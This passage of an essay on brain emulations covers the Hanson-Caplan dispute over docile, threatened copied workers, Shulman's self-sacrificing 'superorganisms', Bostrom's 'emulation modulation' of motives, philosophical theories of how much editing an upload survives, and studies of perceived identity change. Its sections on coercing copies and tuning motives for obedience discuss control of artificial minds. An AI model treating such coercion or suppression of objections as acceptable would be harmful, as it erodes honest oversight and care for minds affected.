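The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, accepts that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group, but thinks Hanson has missed the consequence. In his Econlib review he asks why they wouldn't choose the most robot-like people, workaholics with almost no personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, analogies with ordinary humans would mislead us, and Caplan says in a shorter version of his case on Econlib that it would be silly to discuss emulations' love lives or religion. His objection doesn't depend on editing minds, since employers would find such people already living and copy them exactly.

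Caplan also expects employers to use threats. In another Econlib (2016) post, he imagines a firm making a few dozen copies of a worker and giving them life-or-death reasons to excel. Once the firm knows what the worker can achieve, it can threaten every later copy with pain for falling short. His rejoinder to Hanson, also at Econlib (2016), explains why this knowledge matters. A slave-owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90 per cent of the slaves, because most could never reach the target. With identical copies, the employer can set a target that each can just meet.

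In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson grants that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people now. But working habits have varied widely before. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. Hanson thinks extreme submission is implausible. He adds that, according to research on motivation, threats of pain are useful only for the most routine and physical work. Caplan answers that the people in this research were free to quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly.

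Neither Hanson nor Caplan has good evidence about workers who are highly skilled, unable to leave and easily copied. One Soviet project can't show that fear made its scientists more productive, since they may also have cared about physics or their country. Hanson's studies, as Caplan says, come from a different kind of labour market. Hanson later summarised research on slavery to support his case, but Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of the summary's statements wrong and others open to dispute. Caplan's two predictions also fit together badly, because workaholics who are content to serve don't need threats, and a firm that relies on threats has less reason to look for such workers.

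The main question in the dispute about docility is how strongly it correlates with productivity. Suppose employers copy the 300 most productive of ten billion people and productivity follows a bell curve. Those 300 will be about 5.6 standard deviations above average in productivity, and they will also be unusual in any trait that correlates with it.

| Correlation between docility and productivity | Average docility of those copied, in standard deviations from the human average | Share of humanity less docile than that |
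|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.1 | 13% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | +1.1 | 87% |
| 0.5 | +2.8 | 99.7% |

Even a weak link would produce a noticeably unusual population, though the bell curve may not hold for people this rare. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, which suggests the correlation is near zero or negative. But those people became productive in an economy where they could choose their projects and keep much of what they earned. An employer who owned the worker might measure productivity differently and give more weight to obedience.

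Caplan tested how much this matters by checking five pages of Hanson's book on the assumption that emulations would be robot-like. He wrote in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* that, if he was right, emulations would mainly be upset by doing a bad job for their human creators. He judged Hanson about 80 per cent wrong. Hanson counted 12 disagreements in 19 usable claims, or 63 per cent, and traced six of them to the robot-like assumption. Without that assumption, by Hanson's count, the figure would have been about 31 per cent. Much of what we can predict about an economy of emulations seems to depend on who selects the emulations and what they select for.

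In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also replies that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. That gives makers a reason to offer good terms at first, but it protects later copies less, since they may end up with someone who never made any promises. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole one copy of an upload, millions of copies might be tortured into working as slaves.

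### Copies that put the group first

An employer who runs many short-lived copies needs them to accept deletion. Shulman argues that this would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The methods described earlier, such as restarting from a rested state and deleting failed variants, work best if the copies don't try to escape. If competition has already pushed wages down to the cost of computing, a superorganism with even a modest advantage could bid up the price of computers until self-interested emulations couldn't afford to run.

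Such loyalty could arise without editing. Some people already think continuity of memory and character is what matters in survival, so they might not mind deletion if a nearly identical copy carried on. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects. Education could strengthen these attitudes, and even a selfish upload might want its copies to be educated this way. An upload that makes two copies and cares equally about both will usually get more of what it wants if they also care equally about each other.

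Shulman expects superorganisms to be powerful and possibly dangerous. He imagines two countries, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but sure to lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants in retaliation. Self-interested people would have good reason not to attack, but for a superorganism the loss would resemble ordinary deletion, because it could replace its members once it had built new computers. The same loyalty could also help keep the peace. Two countries that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams from copies whose loyalties each side had tested, and keep resetting the copies so that their values didn't drift. A government could also staff its whole police force with copies of one trusted mind, which could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

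Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are expensive to maintain, and that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the same gains. Terms can be agreed before copies are made, including that they will stop running when they can no longer pay. Resetting everyone to one saved state would also slow innovation, because copies learn different things in different jobs and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. Evolution has long selected for humans who are loyal team members, so pushing our minds further in that direction might reduce our mental agility.

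Hanson's point about innovation is convincing for jobs that reward long experience, but his contracts are a less convincing substitute for loyalty. One upload signs the agreement, but its copy faces deletion a week later and may feel differently about it. Someone then has to enforce the contract, so Shulman's groups would have the greatest advantage where courts were weak or the dispute was between countries.

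Both accounts suggest that Joan's employer needs each new copy to match the saved version it tested, because a small difference could change the copy's loyalties. The employer has little reason to care whether that version matches the biological Joan, so it might pay for perfect copying from one emulation to the next even after accepting a rather poor copy of her.

### Competition and the tuning of motives

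Over a longer period, competition might remove much more than leisure. Nick Bostrom's 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution" warns, in Shulman's summary, that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely eliminate happiness, conscious experience and humour. This could happen even if nobody wanted it. If copies that never joke produce slightly more, and every emulation earns barely enough to pay for its computer, those that joke will gradually be replaced.

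Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a guide to that part of the book, artificial minds might outsource so much of their thinking that they become less distinct as individuals. If Joan's emulation bought its legal reasoning from one supplier and its judgement of clients from another, little of Joan might eventually remain. In the worst case, an advanced civilization would continue with nobody to benefit from it. The guide adds that good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection in new conditions.

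Hanson's defence of breaks, friendships and wandering thoughts answers this only while they remain useful. He says that minds shaped by full competition won't be exactly like ours, and he offers no long-term assurances. Humour may help a team of human lawyers get on, but it would do less for copies that already know how each will react, and nothing for a module that checks clauses. But Bostrom's outcome requires minds that can lose these parts and still work well, so they would have to be much more malleable than Hanson's selection model requires.

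Some makers would adjust an emulation's motives to make it safe, which Bostrom calls "emulation modulation". If people reached powerful machine intelligence by emulating brains, they might use digital equivalents of drugs to change what an emulation wanted, perhaps before making it more intelligent. Bostrom leaves open whether such methods would be precise enough. They may not be, because a drug-like change might make Joan's emulation generally calmer or more trusting without determining what it would do when keeping a promise to one person meant harming another. Engineers who could specify values that exactly would probably understand them well enough not to need the drugs.

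A method that made Joan's emulation more cooperative would also interest her employer. The safety researcher might want the emulation to listen to objections, while the employer might want it to stop raising its own. A test that measured only how often the emulation obeyed couldn't distinguish the two results.

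## How much can a person change and still survive?

Enough edits, whoever makes them, might turn an upload into somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* notes that people seem to have reason for special concern about a future person only if they will be that person. If the upload that wakes after the scan isn't Joan, or stops being Joan after its tenth improvement, she may have no more reason to look forward to its life than to a stranger's.

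Three versions of Joan's upload will help to compare the theories. The exact copy matches Joan as she was at the scan. The calm copy is the same except that its maker removed its anxiety before running it. The reworked copy began as an exact copy, but successive improvements have left little of Joan's character. We assume that in each case the scan destroyed her brain and the upload is conscious. Joan may have survived the scan but not the improvements, or she may have died in the scan and been replaced by an upload that survived every improvement.

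### If a person is a living body

On the biological view, a person is a living organism, or at least needs the same living brain. Parfit, in *The unimportance of identity*, applies the bodily version of this view to an imaginary machine that replaces his body on Earth with a replica on Mars. The replica would not be him, because no uninterrupted body connects the two. For the same reason, none of Joan's three copies would be her, not even the exact one. A more accurate scan might still matter to her family, but on this view it would not let her survive.

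Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues against this view with a story about aliens who can see the future. They tell you that within 12 hours a massive stroke will destroy many of your memories and reduce your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can build a perfect replica of you with the faulty arteries repaired, and only one of the two bodies may survive. Most people Walker has asked would choose the replica. He requires the choice to be entirely selfish, to rule out the reply that they only want to spare their families a burden. He also asks us to imagine learning that the aliens have replaced everybody's body every night. We would probably conclude that people can survive this, rather than that we came into existence this morning.

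Walker admits that his story won't convince everyone who holds the biological view. Someone might prefer the replica because it would have the future they had hoped for, and requiring them to choose selfishly may not remove that motive. The repair also changes only the replica's arteries, so its mind is exactly what yours was. Even if Walker is right, the story supports survival only for an exact copy of the mind, and leaves open what happens when the maker changes the mind too.

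Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, is sceptical of uploading for a different reason. He distinguishes a person's character from the self that has it, and thinks the same self can continue through enormous changes in character. But he doubts the self could move to a computer, because a scan copies information and he does not think a self is information. If he is right, the reworked copy may be the same self as the upload that first woke, though neither is Joan. Hauskeller adds that a self might end at a definite point, as water freezes at a definite temperature. Nobody could use such a limit, because whatever replaced the old self would have the same memories and report feeling fine.

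### Direct connections and overlapping chains

Psychological theories make survival depend on the mind instead. Parfit (1973) distinguishes two relations such a theory can use. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the action that carries it out. Continuity requires only a chain of such links. Joan may remember nothing from a particular day when she was ten. But if she remembered it the next day, and has remembered something of the previous day every day since, a chain of memory still joins her to it.

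Repeated edits can remove most of an upload's direct psychological connections to its unedited self, even if each version remains strongly connected to the one before. Suppose each edit replaces a random 10 per cent of the upload's memories, intentions and traits. On average, each edit preserves 90 per cent of the remaining connections to the unedited upload, so the expected share left after n edits is 0.9ⁿ.

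| Edits so far | Connections shared with the previous version | Connections shared with the unedited upload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% |
| 6 | 90% | 53% |
| 7 | 90% | 48% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% |
| 44 | 90% | 1% |

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit counts two stages of a life as strongly connected if they have at least half of the direct connections that normally hold from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Suppose an upload makes one edit a day, and each edit preserves about 90 per cent of the remaining connections. Fewer than half of the original connections survive seven edits, and about 35 per cent survive ten. The unedited version is therefore strongly connected to version six but not to version seven. It is still continuous with every version, because each one is strongly connected to the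 next.

A rule that limits only the size of each edit does not limit the total change. If each edit keeps a share k of the connections and at least a share F of the originals must remain, the upload can accept at most ln F / ln k edits. If at least half must remain, it can accept six edits that each keep 90 per cent, 68 that keep 99 per cent or 692 that keep 99.9 per cent. An upload that replaced a thousandth of its connections every day would lose more than half of the originals in under two years.

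These figures depend on the edits being random. If all ten edits adjust the same tenth of the upload, perhaps by repeatedly retuning its anxiety, 90 per cent remains untouched. If each edit replaces a different tenth, none of the original is left after ten. Both series pass a test that compares each version only with the previous one.

If continuity is enough for survival, even the reworked copy could be Joan, though it has almost nothing in common with her. Likewise, a woman of 90 may have few direct links to the child she was at five, and we don't usually think that the child died. The comparison would be stronger if the upload had lived between its edits and learned from each stage, as the child did.

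Psychological theories also differ on whether the cause of a match matters. According to Steuwer's *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (2020), the relation that matters to Parfit is connectedness and continuity "with any cause", so a scan and a computer should be enough. Naomi Wellington disagrees in *Whole Brain Emulation: Invasive vs. Non-Invasive Methods* (2014), which treats a self as largely self-sustaining, so that each stage of a person has to be caused mainly from within. When a machine scans a brain and rebuilds it elsewhere, too much of the causation comes from outside. Even the exact copy would then fail, for the same reason as the other two.

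### Survival by degrees

Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, argues that identity over time is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and is by nature a matter of degree. There may be no definite answer to whether the reworked copy is Joan. Parfit's *On "The importance of self-identity"*, from the same year, proposes that we could speak of successive selves within one life, and claims that a certain kind of "resurrection" without the same body should count as being as good as survival. On this view, the exact copy would presumably be about as good as survival for Joan, the calm copy nearly as good, and the reworked copy much less good.

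Critics reply that if our future contains nothing but these continuities, we have no reason to care whether we live. Parfit (1982) thinks this is too strong, because without connections of memory and intention "we could neither act nor plan nor even think". Something can matter a great deal even if it comes in degrees, as health does.

A theory of degrees can also guide a decision without supplying a threshold. Suppose Joan's upload can afford 30 more years of computing if it stays as it is, or 100 if it makes itself more employable through a series of edits, each keeping 90 per cent of its connections. If it cares about future years strictly in proportion to connectedness, and we ignore ordinary ageing, the 100 years after ten edits are worth about 35 unedited years, so it should accept. It should also accept 11 edits, which make the 100 years worth about 31, but not 12, which make them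 worth about 28.

Max More, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, develops Parfit's theory in his dissertation *The Diachronic Self*, written in 1995 and posted online in 2014, but draws different conclusions about what we should value. In the third chapter, he argues that our concern for a later stage of ourselves need not be strictly proportional to its connectedness with us now. People may reasonably care more about that stage if they value their lives as a whole, see it as closer to their ideal, or have personal growth as a central aim. More thinks he would survive even if connectedness eventually fell to zero, as long as each stage was connected to the next, though he would prefer to keep some of his present character.

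If More is right, two identical uploads could reasonably make different choices about the same edits. One might see the reworked copy as what it had always hoped to become, while the other might see it as a stranger who would succeed it. More's account permits both attitudes, so Joan can't use it to work out in advance how much change she ought to accept.

### Can an improvement end a person?

The philosopher Susan Schneider worries that an enhancement could end the person who chose it. Her 2019 book *Artificial You* considers the view, popular among people who hope to upload, that a person is a pattern of information. Enhancing someone changes the pattern, so anyone who holds this view needs to explain which changes a pattern can go through and still be the same person. Without an explanation, they don't know whether they would survive the enhancement.

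More agrees with part of this. In his fourth chapter, he argues that the loss of connectedness depends on how extensive a change is, not on whether it is an improvement. Someone who improves drastically and abruptly may cease to exist, just as someone might after a severe stroke. But he thinks improvements usually reduce connectedness less than injuries do, because they tend to add to a trait or alter it without destroying it.

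His way of counting supports this. He measures connectedness by how much of the earlier person remains in the later one, not by how much of the later person came from the earlier one. If Joan's upload has 100 traits, loses ten and gains 900, its connectedness is 90 per cent, although the surviving traits make up only about 9 per cent of the result. This measure seems too generous, because a mind that combined 90 of Joan's traits with 90 of her neighbour's would be 90 per cent connected to each of them, and it could hardly be both women.

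More's main defence of self-transformation is a reply to the philosopher Raymond Martin. Martin imagines a painless operation that makes people stronger, cleverer and more generous but erases some of their memories, with greater improvements erasing more. He believes most people would choose to become their ideal selves even if this meant ceasing to exist, and concludes that becoming who we want to be matters more to us than identity. More accepts that many people would have the operation, but thinks most of them would survive it. He ranks memories of events as the least important connections, and values and long-term projects among the most important. People choose their ideals according to their values, so the ideal self will share those values.

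This works fairly well for Joan's memory. If her upload remembers names better and still cares about the same people, very little of what More considers central has changed. It works less well for a long series of edits, because each version can choose an ideal that fits its own values, and those values may shift slightly with every edit, as Gandhi's did with each pill. More also claims that something isn't really your value if you would give it up. That makes his conclusion too easy to reach, because any value somebody chose to give up would never have been theirs.

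The calm copy is a harder case for his ranking. More suggests judging how central a trait is by its effects on other traits, how many areas of life it influences, how persistent it is, whether it prevails over conflicting traits, and whether the person would feel fundamentally changed without it. Joan's anxiety has lasted most of her adult life and affects both her friendships and her bedtime routine, so it ranks high on several of these tests. But she may see it as something that happens to her rather than as part of who she is. More also distinguishes traits that people value for themselves from those they value as a means to something else. If Joan checks the gas because she wants her family to be safe, a calm upload that installs an automatic shut-off valve has kept the concern for their safety that mattered to her.

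More finds Parfit's daily minimum of 50 per cent arbitrary. He imagines someone who loses 40 per cent of their characteristics every day and gains new ones. After four days only about an eighth of the original remains. The person passes Parfit's test each day, yet More doubts that anyone could cope with such rapid change unless their core values mostly stayed the same. He proposes that people survive as long as they can assimilate the changes, which means fitting new beliefs, desires and abilities in with the rest of themselves.

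This improves on counting because it explains why pace matters. Ten edits over ten years leave the same 35 per cent as ten edits in an afternoon, but the slower series gives the upload time to learn what it's like to be patient before it also becomes ambitious. More declines to say how much change a person can assimilate in a given time. His test also concerns breakdown, so it might not catch a smooth transition in which an upload absorbs every edit perfectly but ends up with nothing of Joan's.

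### Joan as a story, and Joan as a play

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), the philosopher Marya Schechtman takes another approach, arguing that people constitute themselves as persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. The story can be mostly implicit, but it has to fit the facts, and the person has to be able to explain parts of it when asked. This view allows enormous change. The reworked copy might tell a convincing story in which it repaired its memory, then had the confidence to learn Portuguese, and gradually became somebody its old friends barely know.

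The calm copy has a gap in its story unless somebody tells it why it no longer worries. Its maker could hide the gap with false memories of successful therapy, but these would violate Schechtman's requirement that the story fit the facts. It is also unclear whether the exact copy meets this requirement, because that depends on whether it really had Joan's childhood, which is the question in dispute. A thousand copies could tell the story equally well. The narrative approach therefore seems to need some other theory to establish whose story it is.

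David DeGrazia, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, separates these questions in *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005). He accepts a biological account of whether somebody literally survives, and uses narrative identity to discuss which changes they can make their own. On the biological account, Joan does not survive the scan. But DeGrazia also thinks living people can change themselves authentically when they choose the change as part of the life they want to create, and an upload might judge its own improvements the same way.

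Walker tries to accommodate both the biological and psychological views by comparing people to plays. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play exists wherever there is a copy. Philosophers call the play a type and each copy a token. Walker thinks the biological view is right about tokens and the psychological view is right about types. If a scan destroys Joan's brain and an exact copy is made, one token of her ends and a new token of the same type begins. She loses something, which explains why people hesitate to be scanned this way, but what she keeps may make the loss worth accepting. A thousand copies would all be Joan in the same sense that a thousand books are all *Hamlet*.

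Critics object that a person can't be a type. A commentary on LessWrong, *Personal identity and uploading by Mark Walker*, points out that types are abstract and that we normally tell people apart by their bodies. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object, which conflicts with what the leading theories of identity assume. Hauskeller adds that a book needs a reader. Two people absorbed in the same page at the same moment have the same thoughts but are still two people.

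Even if the critics are wrong, the comparison leaves it unclear whether the calm copy is still the same person. A *Hamlet* with a misprint is still *Hamlet*, but a version in which the prince makes up his mind in the first act is arguably a different play. Walker doesn't explain how much a type can vary. He also lists enhancement among the reasons to upload, and suggests that it could produce minds further above us than we are above laboratory rats. If such a mind no longer belongs to Joan's type, she has given up her token without preserving her type.

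### Gradual and sudden changes

Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest kind. In his example, engineers replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, until after 100 months none of the original brain is left. Replacing any single piece seems unlikely to kill him. If he is the same person after each step as before it, he must be the same person at the end, because identity carries over from one step to the next. Chalmers is less sure about replacing the whole brain at once, but he leans towards thinking people would survive this too.

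He extends the idea to enhancement. If engineers overhauled his mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage, he thinks it would be reasonable to say he had survived, even if his mind ended up with a completely different design. That would support the view that the reworked copy is still the same person.

But gradual improvement changes the mind, unlike gradual uploading. Each new circuit in Chalmers' example works exactly like the part it replaces, so the man has the same mind after 100 months as he had at the start. If each step instead replaced a random 1 per cent of his traits, only about 37 per cent of the original traits would remain, and his friends would have much less reason to believe he was still there. Hauskeller objects more generally that arguments from small steps ignore the reality of change. Removing one grain never seems to turn a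 heap of sand into something else, but if you keep removing grains, there will eventually be no heap.

Chalmers could reply that whether something is a heap depends only on how we use the word, but whether someone has been killed does not. Anyone who thinks the improvements eventually end the person has to say either that one small edit does it or that survival comes in degrees. Degrees of survival seem less strange for improvements than for replacing brain cells, because improvements gradually make the mind less like the original.

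It is also unclear what "gradual" means for software. A maker can pause Joan's upload, change a million settings and restart it, and the upload won't notice how long the pause lasted. Spreading those changes over a year would make no difference if the upload stayed paused throughout. The changes are gradual in a useful sense only if the upload runs for a while between them.

### Is there a usable limit?

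The table gives each theory's likely answer to whether Joan survives, together with any limit on editing that her maker could apply.

| Theory | Exact copy | Calm copy | Reworked copy | Limit on editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | No | No | No | None that affects Joan's survival |
| Psychological continuity, any cause | Yes | Yes, if one trait is a small enough change | Yes, if every step is small enough | On each step but not on the total |
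| Psychological continuity, internal cause only | No | No | No | None that affects Joan's survival |
| Survival by degrees | As good as survival | Nearly as good | Much less | No fixed point |
| Narrative | Only if it can truly claim her past | The same, if it can explain the change | The same, if the whole story holds together | Clear only afterwards |
| Person as a type | As a type | Probably, as a type | Doubtful | Depends on how broad the type is |

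Parfit's 50 per cent is the only exact figure among them, and whether an upload meets it depends on how we weight its traits. Suppose an edit changes 60 of an upload's 100 traits but spares all 15 of its values. If every trait counts equally, the upload keeps 40 per cent of itself and fails the test. If each value counts five times as much as any other trait, it keeps 62.5 per cent and passes. Nobody knows how to show that five is the right number, or even how to decide where one trait stops and the next begins.

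Applying the figure to the total instead of to each day creates another problem. If ordinary life replaces 2 per cent of someone's connections each year, fewer than half are left after 35 years. A cumulative minimum of 50 per cent would imply that Joan at 60 is not the same person she was at 25. Makers could still use such a minimum as a precaution, counting only deliberate edits and stopping well before half the connections have changed, but they shouldn't claim that it marks the point where a person ceases to exist.

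People could also abuse a threshold written into law. Walker warns that if the law treated a replica as a new person, someone could commit murder, step into the machine and escape punishment. Similarly, under a rule based on the 50 per cent figure, an upload could embezzle money, accept seven edits and say that somebody else had done it. This is a good argument for holding edited uploads responsible, but it doesn't show that they are the same people in any deeper sense. More suggests that responsibility might follow a person's values even when their identity is lost.

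Despite the lack of a threshold, the theories mostly agree that the calm copy is Joan if the exact copy is. If a pill cured Joan's anxiety overnight, few people would think she had died, so anyone who believes the exact copy is Joan because of its psychology should believe the calm copy is Joan too. If no upload can be Joan, she has no reason, as far as survival goes, to prefer the exact copy. The main exception is the view that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On that view, the calm copy could be Joan if it ran alone, but not if the exact copy was also running.

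### Before the first run, or after it?

The maker could instead run an exact copy for one second, pause it, remove the anxiety and start it again. The result would be almost indistinguishable from the calm copy, which the maker edited in the same way before running it. On the biological view, Joan is dead in both cases. On Parfit's view, the connections are practically the same, so it shouldn't matter whether the edit comes before or after the first second of running. Neither copy meets Wellington's requirement, because a machine rebuilt Joan's mind from outside before anyone edited it.

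If the order of uploading and editing affects Joan's survival, it must be because of what happens between waking and the edit. Here that gap is one second, which is too short for the upload to assimilate anything. Chalmers' preference for small steps therefore gives little reason to edit afterwards, even though Joan's mind would then change its hardware and its character one after the other instead of both at once.

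The reason for the edit may matter more than its timing. More describes a woman, Sarah, who gives up her plan to read all of Aristotle. A fanatic then imprisons her and forces her to do it. Her earlier intention matches her later action, but More doesn't count this as a real psychological connection because the fanatic's wishes explain what she does. If Joan asked for her anxiety to be removed, the calm copy has the character she chose for it. But if the maker removed it to get a more cheerful worker, the copy matches something she once wanted only by accident. Joan can ask before the scan, so an edit made before the first run can still be her choice.

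Waiting does change who could be lost. If the maker applies an edit that no one could survive before the first run, Joan has not come back, but no upload has died, and the maker can still run the unedited scan. If the upload has been awake for a year, the same edit ends somebody who has new friends and plans for the summer. Restarting the scan would bring back an upload with Joan's memories but none from that year. To recover those too, the maker would need a copy of the upload saved just before the edit.

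## Which changes do people think turn someone into a different person?

Philosophers don't agree on how far Joan's upload can change and still be Joan, but her family will still have to decide whether to treat it as her. Psychologists have asked people to make similar judgements about imaginary patients and relatives with dementia. In most of these studies, changes in kindness and honesty affected people's judgements more than changes in memory. If people judged uploads the same way, they might accept a copy with a much better memory more readily than one that was slightly less kind.

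### Moral traits and memory

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with American participants. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Some read that he thought and acted as before. Others read that he had lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed and 2.7 when Jim couldn't recognise objects. It rose to 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and to 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

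In another study, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person taking it, from 0 to 100 per cent. In the last study, 79 people imagined meeting a friend again after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter his "true self". The table gives the average ratings.

| Kind of trait | A pill removes it (%) | An old friend has changed (%) |
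|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Basic cognition, such as attention and planning | – | 38.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

The averages hide large differences between memories. In the pill study, forgetting how to ride a bike scored only 20 per cent and forgetting time spent commuting scored 22. But losing traumatic memories scored 66, about the same as losing empathy, and losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity mainly through their connection with other people. Joan's family would be much more likely to notice if her upload forgot them than if it forgot her commute.

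Removing anxiety scored 54 per cent, slightly more than losing cherished memories of one's parents. A copy of Joan without her anxiety might therefore seem quite different to the people who know her, even if the edit is minor under most theories of identity.

The other two studies asked which traits would follow a soul into a new body or survive reincarnation, and moral traits again came first. When 118 people chose between pairs of traits, they picked honesty in 89 per cent of the pairs that included it and intelligence in 38 per cent. Believing in souls or reincarnation made no measurable difference to the results. *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025) reports a successful replication of the 2014 work.

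According to Heiphetz et al. (2018), people think that changing a widely shared moral belief, such as one about murder, would alter a person more than changing a controversial one, such as a belief about abortion. People think this about themselves as well as others.

### What relatives of people with dementia report

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) looked for the same pattern in real illness. They recruited 248 people through online support groups to describe a patient, usually their spouse or partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest, tactless or unfeeling. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had ALS, a motor neuron disease that mainly affects movement.

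Relatives rated how much the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Relatives in the three groups reported similar effects on daily life, so the differences don't simply reflect how disabling the illnesses were.

Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to estimate how much each symptom contributed when the others stayed the same. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived loss of identity. The figure was 0.15 for language problems and close to zero for memory loss. The results also suggested that perceived loss of identity explained why moral change damaged relationships, though a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

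The relatives rated both the symptoms and the loss of identity, so those distressed by the illness might have rated everything badly. This can't explain the whole result, because they also rated changes in traits such as curiosity and humour, and those changes barely predicted the loss of identity after controlling for moral change.

The finding about memory is less secure. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed the Alzheimer's patients separately, using a more detailed measure of memory, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28. This was not statistically significant, but with only 114 patients the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their paper gives the corresponding estimate for moral change as 0.56 in one place and 0.52 in another. The results suggest that moral change matters more than memory loss, but they don't establish that memory loss doesn't matter.

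### Changes for the better

Dementia mostly makes people worse, but someone editing Joan's upload might want to make it kinder. In a 2015 paper, "Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect", the philosopher Kevin Tobia tested whether the direction of a change matters. Gage was an American railway worker who survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848, and his friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". Tobia gave people one version of the story in which a kind man became cruel and another in which a cruel man became kind. People were more inclined to think the man was no longer the same person when he became cruel.

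Research on the "true self" suggests this may be because many people believe that others are good deep down, so they see an improvement as bringing out who someone really is. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two earlier studies of this belief with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed their behaviour, and rated from 1 to 9 how well the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. Morally good changes averaged 6.8, neutral changes 5.7 and bad changes 5.2.

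Participants also said whether each change reflected the person's true self, a more superficial self learned from others, or neither. In a story involving alcoholism, about 65 per cent chose the true self after a change for the better, compared with 35 per cent after a change for the worse. But people apparently make exceptions to their belief that the true self is good. In one story about a boss, only 44 per cent chose the true self after a change for the better, compared with about 59 per cent after a change for the worse.

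They also disagree about what counts as an improvement. Some of Lee and Feldman's stories described changes that liberals would tend to welcome, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and others described changes that conservatives would, such as from atheist to religious. On average, liberals rated the first kind 6.1 and the second 4.9, while conservatives rated them 5.6 and 6.6. If an edit made Joan's upload religious, her devout sister might think the real Joan had emerged, while her atheist daughter might think the maker had replaced Joan with someone else.

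In other studies, large moral changes seem to disrupt identity whether they are good or bad. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a research summary, describes work by Prinz and Nichols in which both kinds of change disrupted identity more than memory loss did. In the 2014 pill study, curing psychopathy scored 74 per cent, higher than removing empathy. In the old-friend study, the direction of the change made only a small difference. Changes such as becoming cruel or selfish averaged about 65 per cent, and changes such as becoming generous or honest averaged about 59.

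These results don't necessarily conflict with Tobia's. Someone can think that a cured psychopath has changed enormously and also that he is finally himself. But the results do make edited uploads harder to test. Testers who approve of an edit may describe its effects as the real Joan coming through and fail to record how much has changed. It would be better to ask people who knew Joan to rate particular traits without telling them what the maker edited.

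### Adjusting a living brain

Deep brain stimulation is probably the nearest real case to changing a setting in an emulation. Surgeons place electrodes in a patient's brain and connect them to a device that sends electrical pulses, which doctors can adjust. Doctors use it mainly to treat movement problems in Parkinson's disease, and researchers are testing it for psychiatric disorders such as severe depression. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) notes that some Parkinson's patients have developed hypersexuality after treatment and others have become more apathetic. In psychiatric treatment, changing the patient's moods and behaviour may be the purpose.

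Patients who benefit from deep brain stimulation often say that it has restored them. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports interviews with six patients and five caregivers before the operation and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who improved felt reconnected with who they had been before the illness, though still far from who they wanted to be. Their relationships mostly benefited, but families had to adjust to someone who no longer behaved like an invalid. Recovery can also be disorienting. In *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, one recipient felt "more like my true self", while another complained that "no one tells you how to restart your life all over again."

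Patients and families don't always see the same changes. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a study in which Pham and colleagues tested 40 Parkinson's patients before surgery and three months afterwards. Relatives thought the patients had become worse at considering consequences before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged on this. *Losing Meaning*, a philosophical paper, points out that some patients insist they haven't changed, or feel they have returned to a more energetic former self, even when their families disagree. An edited upload might also see itself differently from how others see it, so its own report would be poor evidence of whether it had become reckless, though still important evidence of how it felt.

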